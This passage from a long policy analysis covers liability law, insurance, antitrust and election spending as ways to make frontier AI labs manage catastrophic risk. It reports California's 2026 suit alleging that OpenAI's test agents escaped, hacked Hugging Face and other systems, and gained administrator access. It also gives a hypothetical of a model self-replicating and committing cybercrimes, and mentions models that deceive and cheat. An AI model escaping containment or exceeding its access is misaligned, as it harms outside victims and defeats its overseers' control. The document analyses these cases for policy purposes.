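| Negligence | The lab failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Compensation |
| Strict liability | The lab's activity or defective product caused the harm, however careful the lab was | Compensation |
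| Public nuisance | The lab unreasonably interfered with a right that the public shares | An end to the conduct, and sometimes money to remove the danger |

Under negligence law, a lab that has taken every reasonable precaution pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to run fewer risky tests. Strict liability, which courts apply to defective products and to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, would give the lab a reason by making it pay for those accidents too.

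### Harm that a lab cannot pay for

If a lab worth $1 trillion could spend $20 billion on a precaution that removes a 1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the precaution would be worth $100 billion to society. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. A court that followed Hand would find the lab negligent if it skipped this one. But the lab can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so the precaution would be worth only $10 billion to its owners, and they would decline it.

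Steven Shavell analysed the general point in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a disaster has probability p and would cause harm H, preventing it is worth pH to society. A lab that can lose at most W values prevention at only p times the smaller of H and W. Strict liability doesn't help, because the lab already expects to lose everything if the disaster happens. In the example, only a lab worth more than $2 trillion would pay for the precaution, and a lab worth $50 billion would value it at $500 million.

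Firms do seem to behave this way. The economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape their liabilities through bankruptcy. Small producers then did less environmental damage and produced less, and larger firms with better records took over most of the production they gave up.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging labs for catastrophic risks while they can still pay. When a lab causes a modest accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger danger.

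Suppose a careless way of testing models has a 10% chance of causing $10 million of damage and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million. A court couldn't collect $10 trillion afterwards, but it could add $1 billion to the damages for each $10 million accident. Since the chance of such an accident is 10%, the lab would expect to pay an extra $100 million, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe.

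The break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of accident Weil has in mind, since it did limited damage but exposed a failure that could do far more harm elsewhere. The main difficulty is that nobody knows the true value of the 1 in 100,000 figure, and a jury that is wrong by a factor of ten will set damages ten times too high or too low. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, which would allow only $90 million here. Judges might allow more because they may consider the harm that conduct could have caused, but courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or something close to it. Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation to work as intended.

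### When insurers act as regulators

Legislators could also make labs buy insurance. An insurer charges a premium every year, so a lab would pay for its risks even before an accident, and a careful lab could pay less. But insurance can also make a lab more careless, because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting customers' practices, and refusing to cover those who break safety conditions.

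In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout examines when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the answer but did not fund the research. The record in other industries is mixed. American car insurers fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Other insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or have encouraged customers to meet formal requirements without reducing risk and to hide information.

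Trout argues that insurers can reduce harm only if firms would otherwise take too little care and insurers are well placed to correct this. Labs probably do take too little care over rare catastrophes that would fall on outsiders, partly because their safety research also benefits rivals who did not pay for it, and partly because their founders tend to be optimists. One of Trout's examples, written in 2025, is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Insurers may be well placed to correct labs' lack of care because they have their own money at stake and are outside the race between labs. They have less to correct when accidents hurt customers, who can take their business elsewhere.

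Insurers may not be able to tell a careful lab from a careless one. METR's specialists doubted that Anthropic's own methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one, and an ordinary underwriter would know much less than METR. An insurer that cannot measure the risk may charge every lab the same premium, which would not reward labs for being careful.

At the time of Trout's research in late 2025, brokers generally expected ordinary business policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, such as bad advice or copyright violations. Very few policies mentioned AI, and courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, so insurers had begun to write AI exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was introducing exclusions for generative AI. Some insurers had started to offer cover specifically for AI. Ordinary policies were less likely to cover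 a catastrophe, because policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays for any one error. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower.

Insurers' resources are another limit. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for a single company. All American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, roughly a ninth of the harm in the earlier example. A lab worth $1 trillion could pay $20 billion itself, so compulsory cover would not increase what it stands to lose. At a 1% annual chance of a total loss, the cover would cost about $200 million a year plus the insurer's expenses. A discount on that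 premium could pay for live monitoring of internal tests, but the lab would not spend $20 billion on a precaution to get it.

Trout therefore wants to require insurance only for catastrophic risks. A specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), would cover the few leading developers. As the only insurer, it could not lose customers to a cheaper and less demanding competitor, and it would benefit from safety research that helped any of the developers. Trout would not let a lab meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. The labs might still press a jointly owned insurer to be lenient, but each would have to help pay for the others' accidents.

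### The nuclear pool

American nuclear power already works partly like this. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, the operator of a large plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. With about 95 reactors, the total is roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further damage.

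Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators set up an institute that inspects and rates every plant, and the mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves takes those ratings into account when it sets premiums. The pool only partly explains these arrangements, because the operators also had strong reasons to protect their shared reputation and avoid stricter regulation.

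A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. If five labs each promised $20 billion, it would hold $100 billion, and each lab would want to know whether the other four were monitoring their tests. But the pool would cover only 1% of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Capping liability at that level would also protect labs that could have paid more, so legislators should require the pool without the cap.

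### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), his complaint concerns the risks of OpenAI's internal testing. Most of the other state suits against the company concern ChatGPT's effects on its users.

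Bonta relies on public nuisance and on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, as Xinhua explains. In the complaint, the California Attorney General makes these main allegations:

- OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave deceptively, yet deliberately removed protections while testing them.
- It assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, when it was breaking its own internal policies.
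- It ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.
- Its agents also attacked other targets, including databases of widely used code and foreign government databases of health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.
- It thwarted the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

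Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". That claim matters because OpenAI could otherwise call the break-in a surprise that no reasonable company would have guarded against. The earlier warnings support this claim, although OpenAI can reply that its staff did not understand them.

The nuisance claim is harder because OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company, however serious, did not interfere with a right the public shares. Bonta answers that the tests themselves endanger anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's press release about the suit, essentially puts the externality argument in legal form when it objects to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

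Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and remove the danger. He also wants the company to return any money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations, and pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents OpenAI has admitted to the state as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only about $400,000. Counting misleading statements could produce a far larger sum. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants. An order to change practices may matter more than the money, because a judge can punish a company that disobeys it.

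OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions. He said OpenAI would continue to work with Bonta's office. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that state officials did not think the changes went far enough.

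Pusateri has a point about other labs. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that evaluators including METR have told Congress that many labs rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But judges in negligence cases have long held that common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 an American appeal court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not having working radios, even though most of the industry did not supply them.

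If Bonta wins on nuisance, other labs will learn that they can face court orders over internal tests of models they have never released. Disclosure laws mostly don't cover these tests. If he wins only on the misleading statements, labs can respond more easily, by promising less in public. If a judge rejects the nuisance claim because the tests didn't interfere with any shared right, labs will have less to fear from states over their internal tests, and legislators who want to control those tests will need to write new laws. The two sides may well settle. A settlement would bind only OpenAI, but its terms could become a standard that other states use to judge other labs.

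### Suits over ChatGPT

In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI for negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraud, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable. An executive may fear personal liability more than a fine on the company, unless the company or its insurers would cover it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued in October in a coordinated effort. These suits give labs a reason to protect their users, but little reason to contain an unreleased model.

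### Proof, delay and candour

Claimants may be unable to prove that a lab caused their loss. Investigators could trace the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI, but a criminal who builds a weapon with a model's help may also have used textbooks and other models. British Columbia faces a related problem in its lawsuit over a school shooting, which alleges that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. If the lab in the earlier example thought it had only a one in four chance of losing in court, the precaution would be worth $2.5 billion to it instead of $10 billion.

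A law can make it easier to prove that a defect caused harm. From 9 December 2026, revised EU rules extend strict product liability to software. If technical complexity makes this link excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. But the rules compensate only individuals, so they would not help a company like Hugging Face.

Delay also weakens the incentive. Santa Clara County sued paint makers over lead paint in 2000, and the case, which other Californian governments joined, ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. For a lab that expects a 10% annual return on its money, a $1 billion payment due in 19 years costs about $164 million today. Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving his first subpoena, but a final judgment could still take years. Bad publicity comes sooner, and higher insurance premiums would too.

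The most serious objection to liability is that lawsuits discourage candour. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own count of incidents and a research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawsuits have already made companies more guarded in cybersecurity. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong in a breach, in case the report ends up in court.

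Some existing laws encourage candour while still making people pay for the harm they cause. Californian courts do not accept a later safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence, so a lab can fix a fault without admitting liability. In aviation, people suing over a crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about its cause, but they can use the facts its investigators gather. Legislators could protect a lab's own safety analysis in the same way while leaving its logs available to the people it harmed.

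## Whether governments can slow or coordinate the race

Audits, reporting duties and lawsuits act on one lab at a time, and a lab subject to all three still competes with other labs. A government could instead act on the competition itself, by changing how many labs compete, what resources they have or how fast they are allowed to develop AI.

### Mergers, limits, promises and a public lab

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examined four such policies in their race model and found that each makes society better off only in some circumstances.

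Mergers can help because a market with fewer firms puts more of the same total resources into safety. In other models, however, mergers can increase the danger. In Polborn's 2025 model, the danger begins with the second competitor, and further competitors make all the labs less reckless, so reducing five labs to two would do harm. In the 2013 race model, when the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. If the second and third labs merged and caught up with the leader, the leader would cut its precautions.

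Limits on computing power or other resources always delay AGI in the Chicago model, but they make it safer only when the number of firms is above the critical size. Below that size, they make AGI less safe because firms cut their precautions too. Nobody has measured whether the real industry is above or below it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the best policy may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A government that capped resources when there were many firms would therefore have to loosen the cap once mergers had brought the number below the critical size.

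If a firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. But it is hard to make such a commitment convincing. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was public and unusually clear, yet it lasted less than two and a half years. A commitment can also backfire if a rival will never slow down, because it lets that rival take the lead.

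The fourth policy is a government lab that puts safety before speed. Such a lab could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea, according to UChicago Harris. But a public lab may start racing private firms itself. After a private competitor, Celera, entered the field in 1998, the publicly funded Human Genome Project sped up its timetable and released a rough draft before the finished sequence.

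Labs might also agree to slow down. Whether they would keep the agreement depends on why they race. In the model of Choi and colleagues, two firms sometimes release too early only because each fears that the other will. In that case, both would keep an agreement to wait, since neither gains by breaking it. In other cases, a firm gains by releasing first even if its rival waits, so somebody has to enforce the agreement. Choi and colleagues would like to shrink the first-mover advantage, but they accept that governments have few ways to do so and may need to regulate releases directly.

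### Why rivals fear antitrust law

The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these agreements, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others under the "rule of reason". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, calls a joint pause by AI labs a hard case because a court could readily see it as a restriction of output, a classic offence under the Act. Customers who prove such an offence can usually collect three times their losses.

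Labs that agree to slow down may violate antitrust law even if their motive is safety. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that the Sherman Act does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's xAI is now called. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which could make paid subscriptions less valuable (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built the complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had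 written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

The consumers must prove an agreement, and chief executives can praise the same essay without having made one. According to Vanderpool, the complaint also cites the July petition by lab employees. That part of the case looks even weaker, because American law generally lets competitors lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrict competition.

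Existing law allows a good deal of other cooperation. Labs can usually share safety research, agree on testing standards and test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 with models they had already released. A federal statute on joint research requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Labs can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan in advance. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more freedom to cooperate than the debate about a waiver suggests. Any lab can also slow down on its own, and labs would not be conspiring if they all slowed down because Congress ordered them to.

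According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the labs approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. By "moat-digging", the administration means that the labs want to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a pause would let labs keep selling their current models while delaying spending on the next ones, much as a cartel would want.

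A narrow safe harbour could avoid most of this danger. Felstead suggests changing the joint-research statute to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce risk. A specific event, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability, would have to trigger the limits, and they would have to be temporary, transparent and open to review. Congress should also exclude any agreement on prices, wages or customers, and let every lab join on the same terms. Some lawyers would rather leave the law unchanged. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors about this and offered, as one possible position, that courts can already recognise genuine safety cooperation.

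### Amodei's call and the answers to it

Amodei argues in his September essay that extra time has only recently become useful. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to show the failures researchers feared. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those failures directly. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if labs spend it on alignment. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that time matters even if AI systems do most of the safety research, because those systems also need enough time at each stage.

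He proposes three steps: evaluators inside every lab, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. A second essay, on 30 November, suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself.

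These periods would delay the full automation of AI research by far less than a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a delay of about two months for the longer period and about two weeks for the 14-day one. Postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay automation by only two or three days. The estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but the one for the longer period would have to be too low by a factor of six for the delay to reach a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

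Other labs mostly agreed in principle. OpenAI had said in June that no single company should decide the pace of AI (reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and in August that it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns (reported in Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). By September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Musk wrote that Amodei was right, though he rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open models and concentrate power in Anthropic.

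President Trump rejected the idea within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, The Times of Israel reported. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

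Amodei can sincerely want a slowdown and still keep racing. Anthropic had argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. The Chicago model fits this, since dropping out does not protect a firm from a catastrophe that others cause. A selfish leader might also ask for limits that protected its position, so it helps to look at whom the limits would hurt. A waiting period hurts the leading lab most and gives the others time to catch up, so asking for one is some evidence of sincerity, though 14 days is a small sacrifice. Limits on chip sales to China, which Anthropic also wants, hurt its foreign competitors much more than they hurt Anthropic.

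### The argument about China

One objection to the US slowing its own labs is that China might take the lead. People who make this objection usually claim both that Chinese labs would catch up if American ones slowed down and that this would be worse than rushing to prevent it.

Whether China would catch up depends on how long the American lead is and how much of it a slowdown would use up. Amodei thinks the lead is large enough for American labs to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the lead. Both views could be right, because by Lifland's estimate Amodei's legal waiting period would use up only a few months of the lead. Chinese labs can also learn from American releases, so slowing American labs might slow them too.

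The US government can also try to lengthen America's lead by restricting China's access to chips. Amodei argues that America has ways to slow China down other than racing it, and he supports three bills on chips, according to Mowshowitz. With fewer advanced chips, Chinese labs would have less computing power for training. That could offset part of a modest American slowdown, at least until China can make enough advanced chips of its own.

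Even if China did catch up, slowing down might still be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slowdown cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 10% but raises the chance of a Chinese lead from 10% to 40%. If a catastrophe is a loss of 100, the slowdown reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 10. It also adds an expected loss equal to 30% of the loss from a Chinese lead, so it is worthwhile if that loss is below about 33. People who agree on how fast China would catch up can therefore still disagree about whether to slow down, because they may disagree about how bad a Chinese lead would be.

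The danger of a Chinese lead depends partly on how careful Chinese labs are. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in 2024, but these are weak evidence of what the companies will do. Even if the labs were very careful, there would still be the worry, which Amodei shares, about what an authoritarian state would do with powerful AI that worked as intended.

Amodei and Lifland also want different policies. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and wants to combine a domestic slowdown with export controls and talks with China. Lifland would pause AI research now and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. RAND's model of states competing for AGI suggests their incentives will continue to favour speed, which would make such a deal harder to reach. The White House has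 taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### Checking an agreement

Labs or states would need to check different things depending on what they had promised. A limit on large training runs is fairly easy to check, because these runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks and use a lot of electricity. A waiting period is harder to check, because a forbidden request to a new model can look much like a permitted one, so somebody inside the lab has to read the logs. Amodei therefore calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any slowdown, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators would need records of how the lab used its computers and of every internal use of a new model, and a way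 to report a breach to other labs without revealing trade secrets.

Lifland thinks capping the computing power that labs use for AI research is more promising than blocking models that pass a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. Inspectors can count chips, whereas METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether a model might have crossed a threshold. But governments would have to lower the cap as methods improved. If the computing power needed to train a given model fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs nine times the cap today would fit under the same cap in two years.

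Governments would be much more reluctant than labs to let a rival's inspectors read their logs. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. Inspectors could similarly count advanced AI chips as they left the factory and monitor the largest data centres. A state could try to hide a training run by spreading it over many small sites, but the few factories that can make the chips would be much harder to hide.

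Inspectors would also have to work quickly. If a three-month lead is enough to decide the race, an inspection that uncovers cheating after six months comes too late.

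## Elected officials, industry money and public representation

Elected officials must pass a law or sign a treaty before inspectors can count a lab's chips or a waiting period can bind the lab. Those officials have their own incentives to win the next election, stay on good terms with their party's leaders and spend their time on work that voters will notice.

Public opinion influences American AI labs indirectly. Voters elect legislators, who pass laws and fund the agencies that enforce them. Any of these steps can fail. Voters may worry about AI but vote on the cost of living. Legislators may have no time to learn about AI, or may fear an opponent with rich backers. An agency may lose people before they have learned the job, as happened when the Commerce Department's AI testing centre lost two directors in 2026.

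Suppose each step works 70% of the time, independently of the others. A public demand would then change a lab's conduct about 34% of the time. Even if elections worked perfectly, that would rise to only 49%.

### What voters want

In a Gallup poll, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly because of the environment and their quality of life (Campaign Legal Center, *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, 2026). In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). But people can oppose a local data centre without having a view on how long a lab should test its models.

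In spring 2025, Gallup asked a more relevant question: whether people preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Keeping the rules was the choice of 80%, including large majorities in both parties, while 9% chose speed. The poll was taken before the Hugging Face break-in. Its question mentioned no downside to the rules except slower development, so the result probably overstates how much people would give up for safety.

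Polls like these also do not show whether AI decides anyone's vote. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly any named AI. More might now, but legislators respond to the voters they could win or lose. Those voters may be only a small part of the majority in a poll.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a district wants stricter rules for labs, but only 2% of its voters would choose a candidate based on this issue, and three-quarters of those voters favour the rules. A candidate who backs the rules gains 1.5% of the vote and loses 0.5%. If the candidate expects to lose another 2% to an industry-funded attack, backing the rules means a net loss of 1%, so it is safer to say nothing, even though most of the district wants the rules.

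Legislators can also respond to the part of the problem that voters see. In September 2026, the only AI-related bill that House Speaker Mike Johnson planned to bring to a vote was about data centres. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, named AI safety as one of his party's three priorities after the November election, along with affordability and accountability. In his letter (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he mentions young people's careers, energy bills and farmers' water before the risk of a catastrophe. That order probably comes close to his voters' own priorities.

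### Who paid, and for what

Two rival networks of super PACs dominated AI spending in the 2026 elections. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Leading the Future supports Democrats through a group called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

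Public First wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. The condition matters less than it seems, because paying for a group's lobbying can free other donors' money for its campaigns.

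The published totals differ because one counts donations and the other counts spending. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counts $79 million that AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats. Some of the difference is unspent money, since Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million. The two networks want different laws, so neither total measures pressure in one direction.

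Totals for single races also vary, even when journalists start from the same filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Sataua reports $4.8 million for the South Carolina Senate race, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports nearly $4.1 million. Sataua includes a super PAC that promotes data centres, and whether to call that AI money is a matter of judgement. From the filings, Fortune puts Public First's support of a Nebraska senator at $274,485, and the research group OpenSecrets puts it at $262,625. Differences of this size do not affect any conclusion here. A larger problem is that the filings do not name donors who give through a nonprofit that keeps their names secret.

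### The defeat of Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, lost the primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him.

Sledge's analysis of FEC records puts the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, about $1.8 million less than the total of Sataua's figures. By either count, most of the AI money favoured Bores. Other groups also spent heavily, and total outside spending of more than $40 million made this the most expensive House primary of the year.

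Bores's loss is poor evidence that voters rejected AI regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. It is also poor evidence that Leading the Future's attacks worked, because Bores might have lost without them. He might also have lost by more without Public First's help.

The race may still have affected other legislators. Leading the Future followed the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 model of building a very large fund and using it to punish candidates who favour strict rules. Anyone thinking of writing a frontier AI law now knows that it could bring an $8 million campaign against them, but also nearly twice as much in support, which should make the threat less frightening. But relying on one group of AI donors for protection against another does little to make a legislator more responsive to voters.

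### November's results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. The table uses Sataua's and White's figures to show whether AI money was spent on the winning side in some of the contested races.

| Race | Network and candidate | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a data-centre group, for Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Lost |
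| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First, for Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First, for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | $960,000 | Lost in November |
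| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, against Gabe Evans (Republican) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $270,000 | Won |

Party explains the results of these six races much better than AI money does. Democrats won five, and the exception was Nebraska, where Ricketts beat an independent. Stan reports that Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but two of its own candidates in the table also lost.

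AI as an issue may still have helped the Democrats. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline", and Chow (2026) says in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped shape key races. That is plausible, though the Democrats did so well overall that they would have won many of those seats anyway.

The industry seems to have noticed the anger before election day. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

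### Why win rates mislead

A group can achieve a high success rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the largest network of cryptocurrency super PACs, advertised a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A donation to a certain winner may still buy gratitude, but it does not change who sits in Congress.

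The same election can also be used to argue that money wins or that it loses, depending on how the results are counted. According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, the side with more outside money won 230 of the 332 two-candidate races that had been called, or 69%. Yet only 44% of all the outside money in the general election backed a winner. The Senate Leadership Fund, which supports Republicans, put 3% of its money behind winners, while the Democratic group WinSenate put 100% behind them. A gap that large is unlikely to reflect only how well each group's staff did their jobs.

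Measuring what the money did requires knowing how each race would have gone without it, and experiments come closest to showing that. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising change almost nobody's choice of candidate in a general election, where most people vote for their party. Voters can't rely on party labels in a primary, so money may matter more there, and AI groups did most of their spending in primaries.

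Money can also influence a law without changing any votes, if legislators weaken a bill to avoid becoming the target of a group's election spending. Election filings would not reveal this influence, because the group would never have to spend the money. A group whose candidates lose in November may therefore still have influence, although the losses should make its threats less convincing.

### Congress after the September warnings

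For a few days in September 2026, Congress looked ready to act on AI safety. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Two days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week.

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action but wanted very different things. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Among Republicans, Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session, while Nathaniel Moran, who had co-sponsored the "kill switch" bill, asked for careful policymaking that would let AI flourish. One senior Democrat said privately that Coxon was wrong. Touchberry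 (2026) reported in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that members disagreed within both parties.

Party leaders, who decide what reaches a vote, also disagreed. The Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me", while President Trump saw no role for Congress (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*, 2026). On 16 September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to act before "true catastrophes occur" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the coming recess until safeguards had passed (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). The House had four working days left before the election.

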